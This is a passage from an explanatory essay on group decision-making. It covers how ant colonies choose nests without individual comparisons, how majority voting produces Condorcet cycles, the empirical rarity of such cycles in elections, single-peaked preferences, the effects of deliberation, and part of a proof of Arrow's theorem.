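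A test of this size could miss a small effect. If each of 26 colonies has an even chance of choosing A, between 8 and 18 will choose it in about 97 per cent of experiments, so a decoy that swayed two or three colonies would be hard to detect. The result also does not show whether single ants would have done worse.

Sasaki and Pratt (2011), in *Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals*, gave colonies and isolated ants the same difficult choice. The isolated ants switched their preference between two nests after visiting an unattractive decoy, but the colonies' preference stayed the same. The decoy pushed the isolated ants in a consistent direction, so Sasaki and Pratt argue that the colonies suppressed a systematic error rather than only filtering out random ones. A majority vote would have preserved this bias if each ant had visited all three nests before voting.

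Pratt argues that colonies are more consistent because an ant in a colony usually knows of only one site and so can't make a misleading comparison. But the isolated ants differed in more than the number of sites they saw. Workers rarely choose a home alone, and isolation itself may change how they choose.

### How a colony can compare sites that no ant has compared

In *How collective comparisons emerge without individual comparisons of the options*, Robinson, Feinerman and Franks (2014) tested whether ant colonies need individual ants to compare nest sites. They attached radio tags to the workers of six colonies and offered each colony a dark nest, which these ants prefer, and a light one. Each nest had an automatic door that opened only for certain tags. In one trial, the doors prevented individual comparisons by keeping any ant that had entered one nest out of the other until the colony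 reached a quorum. In a control trial a week earlier or later, every ant could enter both.

Three colonies chose between nests 45 centimetres apart, and all of them picked the dark nest in both trials. The other three had nests only 10 centimetres apart. Two of these split between the nests in both trials, and the third chose the dark nest when the doors prevented comparisons but split when the doors allowed them. The researchers attribute the splits to the doors, which made each recruit wait seven seconds outside, long enough to wander into the neighbouring nest. Preventing comparisons did not slow the colonies, which took a median of 38 minutes to start carrying nestmates in both trials.

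Ants that had seen the light nest but were kept out of the dark one by the doors made an average of 4.3 further visits, compared with 2.3 for ants in the control trial that had moved from the light nest to the dark one. The threshold rule predicts this, since a scout that has found nothing acceptable keeps looking. The experiment shows that colonies can choose well without individual comparisons, but it included no decoy, so it doesn't show whether the lack of comparisons is what protects colonies from decoys.

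Before the threshold model, biologists had seen ants visit two nests and recruit only to the better one, and took this as evidence that the ants compared them. Robinson, Franks and colleagues showed that ants without memory would behave the same way. In their simulation, scouts' standards average 5, with a standard deviation of 1. The poor nest has a quality of 4 and the good nest 6. Each assessment has a random error, also with a standard deviation of 1. A scout accepts a nest if its quality plus the error exceeds her standard, which happens on 24 per cent of visits to the poor nest and 76 per cent of visits to the good one. Of the simulated ants that visited both nests, 98 per cent settled on the good one. In the earlier experiment with real ants, 92 per cent recruited to it.

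The same researchers then tested whether real ants act on comparisons between nests. They tagged 752 ants in six colonies and offered each colony one good nest and two poor ones. Twenty ants visited the good nest, then a poor one, then another nest. An ant that remembered the good nest should have gone back to it, but 11 returned and 9 went to the other poor nest, about what chance would produce. Twenty ants are too few to rule out a mild preference. The researchers also could not exclude a model in which scouts remember earlier sites and adjust their standards, because it predicts almost the same timing.

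The scouts' different standards help the colony tell similar sites apart. Suppose ten scouts have standards from 1 to 10. A site of quality 7 satisfies seven of them and a site of quality 6 satisfies six, so the better site gets more support even though no scout has compared the two. If every scout had a standard of 5, all ten would accept both sites and the colony could not distinguish them. Yamamoto and Hasegawa (2017) argue in *Response threshold variance as a basis of collective rationality* that groups whose members answer only yes or no choose the best option this way. They also report that thresholds vary among workers of another ant, *Myrmica kotokui*.

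A group of this kind should also satisfy transitivity. Each site's score is the number of scouts it satisfies, which does not depend on which other sites are available. If A satisfies more scouts than B, and B more than C, then A must satisfy more than C. A particular move can still depart from this order by chance, because scouts make errors and may find one site before another. By contrast, *Contextuality in Collective Intelligence* cites experiments in which individual wasps and honeybees had intransitive preferences.

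Menu independence follows from the same score. *Nature of collective decision-making by simple yes/no decision units* simulated groups choosing among options with two attributes. Adding an inferior third option changed some individual units' choices but not the group's preference between the first two.

### More options and faster decisions

Dividing the work also helps when there are many sites. Sasaki and Pratt marked ants with coloured dots and offered them eight nests, four good and four poor. Science News reported that lone ants chose a good nest only 50 per cent of the time, no better than chance. Lone ants usually pick the good nest when offered just one of each type, so their preference disappeared when the researchers added more of both, although the nests themselves were no different. Colonies chose equally well from two nests and from eight. Each ant in a colony visited only one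 or two of the eight, so adding nests hardly increased what each ant had to remember.

Decision times provide further evidence about whether ants compare. If a chooser weighs two options against each other, a second option should slow the decision down. If each option simply has its own chance of being good enough, a second option should speed it up. Robinson, Franks and colleagues worked out how many visits a scout following the threshold rule needs on average before she accepts a site. Let p and g be her chances of accepting the poor site and the good site on each visit, and r the chance that she re-enters the site she has just left. If she is equally likely to find either site first, then:

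Average visits = [4(1 − r) + (2r − 1)(p + g)] / [2(2r − 1)pg + 2(1 − r)(p + g)]

If only the poor site exists, the average number of visits is 1/p, so a scout who accepts it on 24 per cent of visits needs about 4.2. If there is also a good site that she accepts on 88 per cent of visits, and r is 0.7, the average falls to about 2.

In *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals*, Sasaki, Pratt and Kacelnik (2018) tested these predictions on 90 colonies and on 92 single ants from 29 other colonies. They offered each colony or ant a good nest with a 2-millimetre entrance, a poor nest with a 5.5-millimetre entrance, or both. They then removed the roof of the old nest and timed how long it took to move all the young to a new one. Single ants took longer when they had two nests to choose from than when they had one, while colonies were faster with two.

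The speed-up was clearest in colonies that chose the poor nest. One explanation is that a colony with two options moves to the poor nest only if that nest gathers enough support before the good one does, so the slow moves to poor nests that happen when there is no alternative are missing from the two-nest trials. Colonies that chose the good nest took about the same time whether or not there was a poor one. The overall differences between one nest and two were not large compared with the variation between trials (p = 0.04 for both colonies and single ants), but they went in opposite directions for colonies and single ants, which is hard to explain if both choose in the same way.

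The result also shows that individual ants can compare nests. A lone ant following the memoryless threshold rule would decide faster with two nests, but real lone ants decided more slowly. They apparently remember and compare nests, which ants in a colony seldom need to do.

Lone ants also spend longer choosing between two similar nests than between two very different ones. This is a poor use of time, since a wrong choice does little harm when the nests are nearly the same. Colonies do not show this delay, and according to *Nest attributes influence choice accuracy, but not decision latency in acorn ants* they move faster when the nests are similar.

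### Choices that lone ants make better

In 2013 Sasaki, Pratt and colleagues had lone ants and colonies choose between nests with different light levels. Colonies were more accurate when the difference was small, but lone ants, who saw both nests, were more accurate when it was large. National Geographic attributes the lone ants' advantage to colonies putting less effort into comparing their options. A scout who finds the worse nest first may accept it and start recruiting, even if she would easily have rejected it after seeing the other. When the difference is small, the colony's many assessments are together more accurate than one ant's comparison because independent errors cancel out.

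A colony's preferences can also depend on its earlier choices. In an experiment described in Live Science's *Experience Influences Ants' Choices, Study Finds*, researchers trained 26 colonies by making them choose repeatedly between nests that differed only in entrance size, and another 28 using nests that differed only in light. They then offered the first group a nest with a small entrance and one with a dark interior. Seventeen of the 26 colonies chose the small entrance, up from ten before the training.

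Whether this counts as incoherence depends on what the colonies learned. A chooser can be consistent over time and still change its tastes for a relevant reason, and a colony that has repeatedly found differences in entrance size might reasonably pay more attention to entrances. But if the earlier choices held no information about which feature matters more, the colonies' later preferences depended only on which choices they happened to face earlier. Either way, having each scout inspect only one site does not protect a colony from influences that change many scouts' standards at once.

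### When recruitment makes a group inconsistent

A colony's scouts judge sites separately, but they also recruit each other, so the more scouts a site has, the faster it gains new ones. The colony needs some of this positive feedback to settle on one site, but strong feedback can make a group's preferences depend on which other options are available, even if no member ever compares two options.

Suppose 100 animals are choosing between two equally good sites. Animals leave their sites at a steady rate and then choose again, and the chance of joining a site is proportional to the square of 40 plus the number of animals already there. An even split does not last, because if 51 animals are at A and 49 at B, slightly more than 51 per cent of those choosing again join A, and its lead grows. The numbers settle when A has 80 animals and B has 20, because 120² is four times 60², so 80 per cent of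 those choosing again join A. If B had started ahead, it would have ended up with 80.

Adding a third site, C, that is just as good turns a four-to-one preference for A over B into a tie. Even if 80 animals start at A and 10 at each of the others, only about 74 per cent of those choosing again join A, so its lead shrinks until each site has a third of the animals. A and B still tie on average if C is slightly worse. If an animal's chance of joining C is proportional to only 95 per cent of the squared figure, C gets about 25 animals, and A and B average about 37.5 each.

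Nicolis, Zabzina and colleagues studied this effect in *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* (2011), using the biologist Jean-Louis Deneubourg's model of how insects recruit each other to food. When feedback is weak, the group has one stable outcome, with the best option slightly ahead. Above a critical strength, there are several stable outcomes, and the group may settle on an inferior option that gained an early lead. The group is most likely to commit heavily to the best option when feedback is near the critical strength. But that strength rises in proportion to the number of options, so feedback that works well for two options is too weak for four, and feedback that works well for four can lead to worse choices between two.

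Nicolis and colleagues judge a decision both by which option comes first and by how strongly the group commits to the best one. In one case with three options, 36 per cent of the group chose the best and 32 per cent chose each of the others. The best option won, but such an even split would be a poor result for a colony that needs to move into a single nest.

The researchers use the model to explain why the slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* violates menu independence. In an experiment by Tanya Latty and Madeleine Beekman, its preference between foods changed when more foods were available. The slime mould is a single large cell that spreads out in search of food and connects what it finds with tubes. It has no separate members, but its parts respond to local conditions without central control. Flow through a tube makes the tube grow, which increases the flow. This feedback is much stronger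 than that of tandem running, in which each scout leads one ant at a time. The weaker feedback may be why extra nests do not change the preferences of *Temnothorax* colonies.

That explanation fits both organisms, but they differ in many other ways, and the ants' feedback is not always weak, since it rises sharply at the quorum, when scouts begin to carry their nestmates. The model's predictions also depend on what limits growth. Zabzina et al. (2014) added a negative feedback that regulates the flow of foragers towards food, and found that very large groups then split evenly between the options again. Their version is consistent with the behaviour of three strains of slime mould.

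### What a human organisation would need

Pratt and Sasaki have suggested that people might learn from the ants. Quoted in Inside Science, they describe "cognitive overload" as a growing problem for human decision-makers with access to ever more data. An organisation could copy the colony by having different people assess different options. A foundation with three grant applications, for example, could give each one to separate readers who never see the other two.

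Dividing the applications among readers prevents a decoy effect only if they judge each application against a standard that does not depend on the others. This is hard for people. A reader who knows that the foundation received an unusually strong set of applications may become stricter without having read them. Readers also remember last year's applications, which can affect their judgments much as earlier choices affected the trained colonies.

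Each application also needs enough readers. Suppose one application deserves 70 points and another 65. If the first goes to a reader who marks 10 points too low and the second to one who marks 10 points too high, they score 60 and 75. Either reader would have ranked them correctly after seeing both, since a reader's strictness affects both scores equally. Dividing the applications among readers therefore prevents the errors that comparison causes, but lets differences in strictness affect the ranking. A colony can average out such differences over dozens of scouts, whereas a foundation may have only two or three readers for each application. One person reading everything is likely to work better when the applications differ greatly in quality, just as a single ant comparing nests does better than a colony when the nests are very different.

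The readers must also want the same thing. The computer scientist James Marshall, who models social insects, told Inside Science that in a colony "the interests of individuals are the same as the interests of the group". A scout therefore gains nothing by exaggerating the quality of her site. But a reader may want a colleague's project to win, and separate assessment makes exaggeration harder to spot because nobody else's score can be compared directly with theirs.

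Even with honest readers, the decoy effect can return at the last step. If each reader gives an application a single score, the foundation only has to pick the highest. But if readers score originality and feasibility separately, someone has to weigh the two, and that person sees all three applications at once. An application that is slightly worse than one of its rivals on both measures could then sway the decision, as the decoy nest swayed the lone ant. Letting readers see each other's scores as they come in creates a different problem, because later readers may follow the early scores, giving the first few readers too much influence.

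A direct test would give the same two closely matched applications to panels in which a different member reads each application, and to individuals who read them all. Half the panels and half the individuals would also receive a decoy. If the decoy changed the individuals' choices but not the panels', that would support the ants' method. The experiment would also need panels whose members each read everything and then vote, since otherwise any advantage might come from having more readers.

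## How majority voting makes consistent members into an inconsistent group

Pooling answers and dividing up the work can each make a group more consistent than its members, but majority voting can make it less consistent. Even if every member has transitive preferences and nobody makes a mistake, the majority's preferences can form a cycle.

### Condorcet's example

Three councillors are deciding whether their town should build a swimming pool. Rosa wants to save money. Tom wants a pool, preferably a cheap one. Priya wants a pool large enough for competitions and thinks a small one would be worse than none.

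| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa | No pool | Small pool | Large pool |
| Tom | Small pool | Large pool | No pool |
| Priya | Large pool | No pool | Small pool |

Rosa and Priya prefer no pool to a small one, Rosa and Tom prefer a small pool to a large one, and Tom and Priya prefer a large pool to none. The council therefore prefers, by two votes to one in each case, no pool to a small one, a small pool to a large one, and a large pool to none.

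A council with these preferences still has to decide, and the usual way is to vote on two options and then put the winner against the third. The person who chooses the order of the votes can then choose the result:

| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pool or small pool | No pool | No pool or large pool | Large pool |
| Small pool or large pool | Small pool | Small pool or no pool | No pool |
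| Large pool or no pool | Large pool | Large pool or small pool | Small pool |

The option that enters last always wins, because it meets the one option that it can beat.

Councillors who look ahead can upset this plan. Suppose the first vote is between no pool and a small pool. Rosa can work out that "no pool" would then lose to the large pool, which she likes least, while the small pool would beat it. She therefore votes for the small pool, although she would rather have none, and the small pool is the final result. But if the chair expects all three councillors to vote this way, the chair can still get any of the three results, because the second order in the table now leads to a large pool and the third to no pool.

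### When policies have several dimensions

The problem can be worse when a policy has several parts that people can adjust separately. Suppose three districts are dividing $100,000. Each wants as much as possible for itself, and anyone may propose a new division. The amounts below are in thousands of dollars.

| Proposal | North | East | South | Districts that prefer it to the previous one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
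| Starting point | 34 | 33 | 33 | |
| First change | 0 | 50 | 50 | East and South |
| Second change | 1 | 0 | 99 | North and South |
| Third change | 98 | 1 | 1 | North and East |

Three majority votes take the districts from a nearly equal division to one in which North gets almost everything. East and South would then vote to return to the original division, which completes a cycle.

The political scientist Richard McKelvey proved a general result of this kind in the 1970s. Suppose each voter has a favourite combination of policies, such as a tax rate and a level of defence spending, and prefers combinations closer to it. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, explain that some combination is sure to beat all others only if the voters' favourites are arranged symmetrically around a central point, which is very unlikely in a large electorate. Without that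 symmetry, a cycle can extend across the whole range of combinations, so that some sequence of majority votes leads from any one to any other, including those that nearly everyone dislikes.

McKelvey's theorem shows that such sequences exist, but not that real votes follow them. For that to happen, someone has to find the right proposals and be allowed to put them to a vote, and the voters have to support each one without considering what later votes it could lead to. In the example, East would have to vote for a gain of $1,000 without noticing that it had started with $33,000. Many assemblies also restrict who may propose amendments and when. The theorem also concerns an unlimited range of policies, whereas an election offers a few parties or candidates, one of which may well beat all the others.

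### How likely a cycle is if rankings are random

To estimate how common cycles should be, theorists often assume an impartial culture, in which each voter is equally likely to hold any ranking, independently of the other voters.

Three options can be ranked in six ways, and the first of three voters may hold any of these rankings. For a cycle, the second voter must hold one of the two rankings that rotate the first voter's by one or two places, as Tom's and Priya's rotate Rosa's, and the third voter must hold the other. The probability of a cycle is therefore 2/6 × 1/6 = 1/18, or about 5.6 per cent.

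For a very large electorate the figure is 8.8 per cent. A random ranking puts option A either above both B and C or below both of them two times in three, so a voter who prefers A to B usually prefers A to C as well. The correlation between these two preferences is 1/3. When the electorate is large, the probability that A wins both contests is

1/4 + arcsin(1/3) / 2π ≈ 0.304.

B and C each have the same chance as A of beating both rivals, and at most one option can do so. The probability that some option does is therefore 3 × 0.304, or 91.2 per cent. In the other 8.8 per cent of cases, the majority has a cycle. If the voters decided each pair by a separate coin toss, the correlation would be zero and cycles would occur 25 per cent of the time, as they did for the wine tasters who guessed. The voters' consistency therefore makes the group more consistent, but not completely consistent.

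A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote. If a very large electorate ranks the options at random, the chance that no Condorcet winner exists rises from 8.8 per cent with three options to 17.5 per cent with four, 25 per cent with five and 49 per cent with ten.

These figures depend on an exact balance between the possible rankings, which real electorates rarely have. Suppose that 95 per cent of voters hold random rankings and the other 5 per cent all rank the options A, B, C. On average, A then beats both B and C by five percentage points, and B beats C by the same margin. With 10,000 voters, chance typically moves each margin by only about one point, so the probability of a cycle is less than one in a million. As with the wine tasters, a large vote reveals even a slight common tendency. That tendency can also be towards a cycle. If the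 electorate consists of three equal groups with the rankings of Rosa, Tom and Priya, the majority has a cycle no matter how many people vote. How often cycles occur in practice therefore depends on what people actually prefer.

### How often cycles occur in practice

Most elections don't show whether majority preferences form a cycle, because voters mark only their first choice. Researchers have to use surveys or the few elections in which people rank the candidates. Gehrlein (2006) judged that cycles were not widespread, though some elections clearly had them. Van Deemen (2014), in *On the empirical relevance of Condorcet's paradox*, reviewed 47 studies covering 265 elections and concluded that the importance of cycles was "still unsettled".

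Kurrild-Klitgaard (2001), in *An Empirical Example of the Condorcet Paradox of Voting*, found a well-documented cycle in a Danish poll that asked voters to compare possible prime ministers two at a time. Regenwetter and colleagues (2007), in *The unexpected empirical consensus among consensus methods*, examined four American Psychological Association elections, each with five candidates. They compared pairwise majority voting with plurality voting, which counts only first choices, and with the Borda count, which scores each candidate by how often voters rank them above the others. The three methods produced largely the same outcomes, which would be surprising if cycles were common.

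Barbaro and Kurella have since carried out a much larger study. They used surveys taken after 253 national elections in 59 countries, in which 424,413 people rated parties or candidates from 0 to 10. They turned each person's ratings into a ranking, which guarantees that every individual's preferences are transitive, and then compared the parties or candidates in pairs.

Of the 212 parliamentary and 41 presidential elections, only Peru's 2011 presidential election lacked a Condorcet winner because of a cycle. When the researchers weighted the survey answers to correct for under-represented groups of voters, that cycle disappeared and Alejandro Toledo became the Condorcet winner. A cycle can also occur among less popular options even when another option beats them all, so the researchers checked every set of three parties or candidates. They found cycles in five of the 8,099 sets (0.06 per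 cent).

A survey may miss a cycle that exists in the population, or show one that doesn't exist there. Regenwetter and colleagues had earlier treated this as a separate problem, because the majority in a sample can differ from the majority in the population. Barbaro and Kurella tested for it by redrawing each sample at random 10,000 times. In 198 of the parliamentary elections, none of the redrawn samples had a cycle that left the election without a winner. The clearest exceptions were Peru's parliamentary election, where about 18 per cent of the redrawn samples had such a cycle, and Iceland's in 2003, where about 11 per cent did. Weighting removed the cycles in Peru, but it produced them in 11 per cent of samples for Croatia's 2007 election.

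Ranked ballots give similar results for public elections. *BallotRank* (2026) covers 538 ranked-choice elections in the United States, all but two of which had a Condorcet winner. It also covers 22,309 polls from a free online voting service, of which only 74 per cent had one. The online polls with a Condorcet winner averaged nine options and 33 voters. With so few voters, some of the other polls may have had ties rather than cycles.

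*Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) separates ties from cycles in a collection that goes well beyond politics and includes Formula 1 and Tour de France results. In 86 per cent of its cases, one option beat all the others, and in another 8 per cent, at least one option lost to none. The remaining 6 per cent must contain cycles, because if every option loses to another, following the chain of defeats eventually leads back to an option already passed. Cycles are rare in national elections, but 35 per cent of the cases that ranked cities had a cycle of this kind.

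### Why national elections rarely have cycles

Barbaro and Kurella's explanation is that most people judge parties largely by ideology. In their data, people gave lower ratings to parties they placed further from themselves on a left–right scale. A party in the centre may have few enthusiastic supporters, but few voters rank it last.

The Dutch election of 2017 shows how this prevents cycles even in a close contest. The three leading parties in the pairwise comparisons were GroenLinks on the left, D66 in the centre and the VVD on the right. Among 938 respondents, D66 led the VVD by 342 to 327, and the VVD led GroenLinks by 376 to 368. D66 also narrowly beat GroenLinks. Although the margins were small, a cycle would have required, for example, GroenLinks to overtake the VVD while the VVD overtook D66. Most people who prefer GroenLinks to the VVD also prefer D66 to the VVD, so a sample with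 more of them would help GroenLinks but also increase D66's lead. Only about 5 per cent of respondents ranked GroenLinks first, the VVD second and D66 last, which is the ranking that would help with both changes.

### Riker and Mackie on what cycles mean for democracy

In *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), the political scientist William Riker argued that cycles undermine the idea that elections reveal the will of the people. If every option would lose to some other, the winner depends on the order of the votes or on who controlled the agenda. Riker also relied on Arrow's theorem, which extends the problem beyond majority rule. According to Ingham (2013), critics have mainly responded by denying that such paradoxes are frequent and unavoidable, an argument that Gerry Mackie has developed in most detail. In *Democracy Defended*, Mackie argued that cycles are rare and disputed Riker's historical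 examples.

The newer evidence supports Mackie about national elections but is less informative about legislatures, which were important to Riker's argument. Voters choose among parties already on the ballot, but a legislator can draft an amendment to split the majority behind a bill, and a survey of voters cannot show how often this works.

The choice of procedure also matters when there is no cycle. Barbaro and Kurella found that the Condorcet winner became the largest party in only 61 per cent of parliamentary elections held under proportional representation. In the Mexican presidential election of 2000, Vicente Fox won the most votes although, according to the survey, he would have lost to each of his main rivals in a two-way contest. The Condorcet winner came third. Mackie can reply that a majority choice at least exists in such cases, and that the voting system failed to select it.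 That objection applies to particular voting systems rather than to the whole idea of a popular will, which Riker was criticising.

Some political scientists doubt that cycles are harmful. Nicholas Miller argued in 1983 that they can protect minorities, because when majorities shift, people who lose one vote can hope to be in the majority on a later one. If the same majority won every vote, everyone else would lose permanently.

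### Single-peaked preferences and the median voter

The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting cannot produce a cycle if the members' preferences are single-peaked. Preferences are single-peaked if one can arrange the options in a line so that every member has a favourite and likes other options less the further they are from it in either direction. For example, a member who thinks the minimum wage should be $12 would prefer $13 to $14, and $11 to $10. Members may disagree about which option is best, but the same arrangement must work for all of them.

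The median member is the one in the middle when members line up in the order of their favourites. That member's favourite, M, beats every other option. To see why, suppose the number of members is odd and nobody is indifferent between any two options.

1. Take any option to the left of M. The median member and everyone whose favourite is M or further right prefer M to it, because it is further from their favourites in the same direction. Together they form a majority, so M wins.
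2. The same argument with left and right exchanged shows that M beats every option to its right.
3. Remove M from the list. The members' preferences among the remaining options are still single-peaked, so one of these beats all the rest. Repeating this step puts all the options in order, and the majority's preferences agree with that order on every pair. There is no cycle.

The person who sets the order of the votes now cannot change the result as long as M is among the options, because M beats every other option whether it enters first or last. Members also have little reason to misrepresent their favourites. If a member to the left of the median pretends to want something further left, the median stays where it is.

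The councillors' preferences about the pool are not single-peaked. Preferences over three options are single-peaked only if the options can be ordered so that nobody ranks the middle one last, but each option here is some councillor's last choice. In the natural order, by size, the small pool is in the middle, and Priya ranks it last. If she preferred a small pool to no pool, the small pool would beat both of the other options.

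The economist Amartya Sen showed in 1966 that a weaker condition is enough. Every set of three options must include one that no member ranks first, one that no member ranks in the middle, or one that no member ranks last. The condition holds, for example, when everyone either loves or hates one of three candidates, so nobody ranks that candidate second. As with Black's theorem, the simplest version assumes that the number of members is odd and that no member is indifferent between options.

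Large electorates rarely meet even Sen's condition exactly, because their voters collectively hold almost every possible ranking. But cycles become unlikely well before everyone fits the pattern, so researchers measure how close a group is to being single-peaked. They find the line that fits the most members and calculate the share of the group that fits it. If 80 of 100 members fit the best line, the group scores 0.8. With three options and no ties, the score is at least two thirds, because each line fits four of the six possible rankings. The lines therefore fit two thirds of the members on average, and the best line must fit at least that share. With four options, the minimum is one third.

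### Whether discussion prevents cycles

Discussion could prevent cycles even if people still disagree about what to do. In a paper on two concepts of agreement, List observes that "meta-agreement", or agreement on what the choice is about, may be enough. Suppose people discussing energy policy come to see it as a choice between low cost and clean air. They learn that coal is cheap but dirty, gas is cleaner but more expensive, and wind is the cleanest and most expensive. If each person then picks a favourite and ranks the other options by their distance from it, the group's preferences are single-peaked, even if some people want coal and others want wind.

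In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (2013), List, Luskin and colleagues tested this with nine deliberative polls. In a deliberative poll, researchers interview a random sample of people, send them balanced briefing material and bring them together for a weekend. The participants discuss the subject in small groups, question experts, and then answer the original questions again. The nine polls covered thirteen issues, including electricity supply in Texas, the future of the British monarchy and the proposal to make Australia a republic.

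Across all thirteen issues, the share of people who fitted a common line rose by an average of 0.101. The increase came entirely from issues that had received little or moderate public attention. For the ten issues on which the researchers could measure knowledge, the last two columns compare participants who knew more about the subject at the end with those who knew less.

| Public attention beforehand | Issues | Share before | Share after | Change among those who knew more | Change among those who knew less |
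|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7 | 0.486 | 0.627 | +0.209 | +0.133 |
| Moderate | 3 | 0.308 | 0.424 | +0.130 | +0.103 |
| High | 3 | 0.751 | 0.745 | +0.081 | −0.106 |

The largest rise, from 0.515 to 0.803, was on whether towns around New Haven, Connecticut, should share property-tax revenue. An experiment within that poll suggests that the discussion itself caused the rise. Half of the participants discussed tax sharing first and the local airport second, and the other half did the reverse. In both groups, most or all of the rise came while the group was discussing tax sharing.

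Agreement among the participants about the best option increased on only four of the thirteen issues and fell slightly on average. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) reports a similar result from two online deliberative polls covering 32 countries and nearly 8,000 people. On almost every question, discussion changed who favoured a proposal more than whom, so those most in favour beforehand were less reliably the most in favour afterwards. But it brought the group closer together on some issues and drove it apart on others.

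The thirteen issues provide only indirect evidence that discussion prevents cycles. Before the participants talked, every issue already had an option that no other could beat, so there was no cycle at the top for discussion to remove. Discussion clearly changed the winner on eight of the thirteen. In two of the Texas polls, for example, the majority's favourite moved from wind and solar power to conservation. The method of counting stayed the same, so these changes came from communication.

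Riker had accepted that a shared view of the issues would prevent cycles, but he expected such agreement only on "issues of minor importance". List and colleagues reply that an issue can be important without being prominent, as was the case with electricity supply in Texas before the polls.

Sahrani (2025), in *Modelling Meta-Agreement through Deliberation*, reports an objection by Ottonelli and Porello that meta-agreement requires people to share exactly the same understanding of the issue and of where each option stands on it. This may be no easier than agreeing on what to do. Even if they do share that understanding, their preferences need not be single-peaked. Priya could accept that the only question is how large the pool should be, agree with the others about the size of each option, and still prefer no pool to a small one.

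### When discussion creates a cycle

Soroush Rafiee Rad and Olivier Roy simulated group discussions in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation* (2021) and found that discussion can also make a group's preferences less coherent. In their model, members start with random rankings of three options and announce them one at a time. After each announcement, the others may move towards the speaker's ranking. How far they move depends on how much weight they give their own opinion. Discussion usually brought members closer to a version of single-peakedness that allows ties at the top. But when members were strongly attached to their own opinions, it tended to create incoherent group preferences.

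A calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose members never rank two options equally, and measure the distance between two rankings by the number of pairs on which they disagree. Each member gives a weight of 0.8 to their own ranking and 0.2 to the speaker's, and adopts the ranking with the lowest value of

0.8 × (distance from own ranking)² + 0.2 × (distance from speaker's ranking)².

These members change their ranking only when the speaker has exactly the opposite one. In that case, the two disagree on all three pairs. Keeping the ranking scores 0.2 × 9 = 1.8, while giving way on one pair scores 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6, so the member gives way. If they disagree on only two pairs, keeping the ranking scores 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 and giving way on one scores 0.8 + 0.2 = 1, so the member keeps it.

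The discussion can therefore settle only when no two members hold opposite rankings. The six possible rankings form three pairs of opposites, so at most one ranking from each pair survives. In six of the eight ways to choose one from each pair, there is an option that nobody puts last, so there is no cycle. The other two sets are Condorcet's example, which is the rankings of Rosa, Tom and Priya, and the reverse of those rankings. If discussion leaves the group with either set, the majority still has a cycle unless more than half of the members share one ranking.

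Sahrani repeated the simulations with 51 voters who could not express ties. When voters gave their own opinion a weight below 0.73, no cycles remained after discussion. Between 0.73 and 0.85, groups that began without a cycle could acquire one, and exactly three rankings always survived. This happened only when Sahrani measured distance as the number of pairs in dispute. Under the other two measures Sahrani tried, all six rankings survived in that range.

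The danger seems to depend on everyone being about equally stubborn. In *Anchoring as a Structural Bias of Deliberation*, Rafiee Rad, Braun and Roy gave each speaker a random amount of influence instead, and fewer than one result in 100,000 was incoherent. But the group's final ranking then depended heavily on who spoke first. In groups of 26 or more, the first speaker's original ranking was at least as close to the group's final one as anyone else's in more than a third of the simulations, compared with about 8 per cent for members who neither spoke first nor had the most influence. The order of speaking thus gave the first speaker an advantage like the one that the order of voting gives the chair of the council.

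## What Arrow's theorem and its relatives say a coherent group must give up

A council whose majority preferences form a cycle could switch to another aggregation rule, but Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule can guarantee coherence if it must also meet four other modest-looking conditions. For Arrow, a group is coherent if its ranking of the options is complete and transitive, with ties allowed.

### Arrow's five conditions

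Arrow studied rules that take each member's ranking and return a ranking for the group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives his conditions in their modern form:

- **Unrestricted domain:** the rule returns a result for every possible combination of complete and transitive rankings by the members.
- **Social ordering:** the result is always complete and transitive.
- **Weak Pareto:** if every member strictly prefers A to B, so does the group.
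- **Independence:** if each member ranks A against B the same way in two situations, the group also ranks A against B the same way in both.
- **Non-dictatorship:** there is no member whose strict preferences always become the group's, whatever the others want.

Arrow's theorem is that if a finite group has three or more options, no rule meets all five conditions. Giving up any one of them makes a rule possible:

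| Condition given up | A rule that meets the other four |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | Majority rule, for an odd number of members with single-peaked preferences |
| Social ordering | Majority rule |
| Weak Pareto | Ranking the options alphabetically |
| Independence | The Borda count |
| Non-dictatorship | Adopting one member's ranking |

Unrestricted domain is a strong requirement because the rule has to handle every combination of rankings. Three options can be ranked in 13 ways if ties are allowed, so three members can produce 13³, or 2,197, combinations. Arrow imposed the requirement because people choose a voting rule before they know what the voters will want. He accepted that they sometimes know enough to exclude some combinations, for example when everyone cares only about their own share. But majority preferences can still form a cycle in that case, as they did for the three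 districts that divided $100,000.

Arrow's independence condition is easy to confuse with menu independence. Arrow's condition compares two sets of preferences over the same list of options, while menu independence compares two lists of options with everyone's preferences unchanged. Arrow may have added to the confusion by illustrating his condition with a candidate who dies after the voting, which changes the list of available candidates but nobody's preferences.

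### Why the conditions produce a dictator

A standard proof shows that any rule meeting the first four conditions must have a dictator. A coalition is decisive for A over B if the group prefers A to B whenever every member of the coalition does, whatever everyone else prefers.

The proof begins by showing that a coalition that can decide the group's preference between one pair of options can do so for every pair. Suppose the group prefers A to B whenever everyone in the coalition does and everyone outside it prefers B. Suppose also that the coalition's members rank the options A, B, C, while everyone else puts B first and ranks A and C in either order.

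1. The group prefers A to B, because the coalition prevails on that pair.
2. The group prefers B to C, because every member does.
3. By transitivity, the group prefers A to C.

The outsiders could have ranked A and C either way, so their opinions on that pair made no difference, and by independence neither did anyone's opinion of B. The coalition is therefore decisive for A over C. If its members instead rank the options C, A, B, and everyone else puts A last, the same reasoning makes the coalition decisive for C over B. Repeating these steps shows that it is decisive for every pair.

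The rest of the proof shrinks the coalition. Take the councillors who disagreed about a swimming pool, and suppose that Rosa and Tom are together decisive. Rosa ranks the options no pool, small pool, large pool. Tom ranks them small, large, none, and Priya ranks them large, none, small. Rosa and Tom both prefer a small pool to a large one, so the council does too. There are now two possibilities:

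- The council prefers no pool to a large one. Only Rosa wants this, so she has prevailed alone against everyone else, and her power spreads to every pair.
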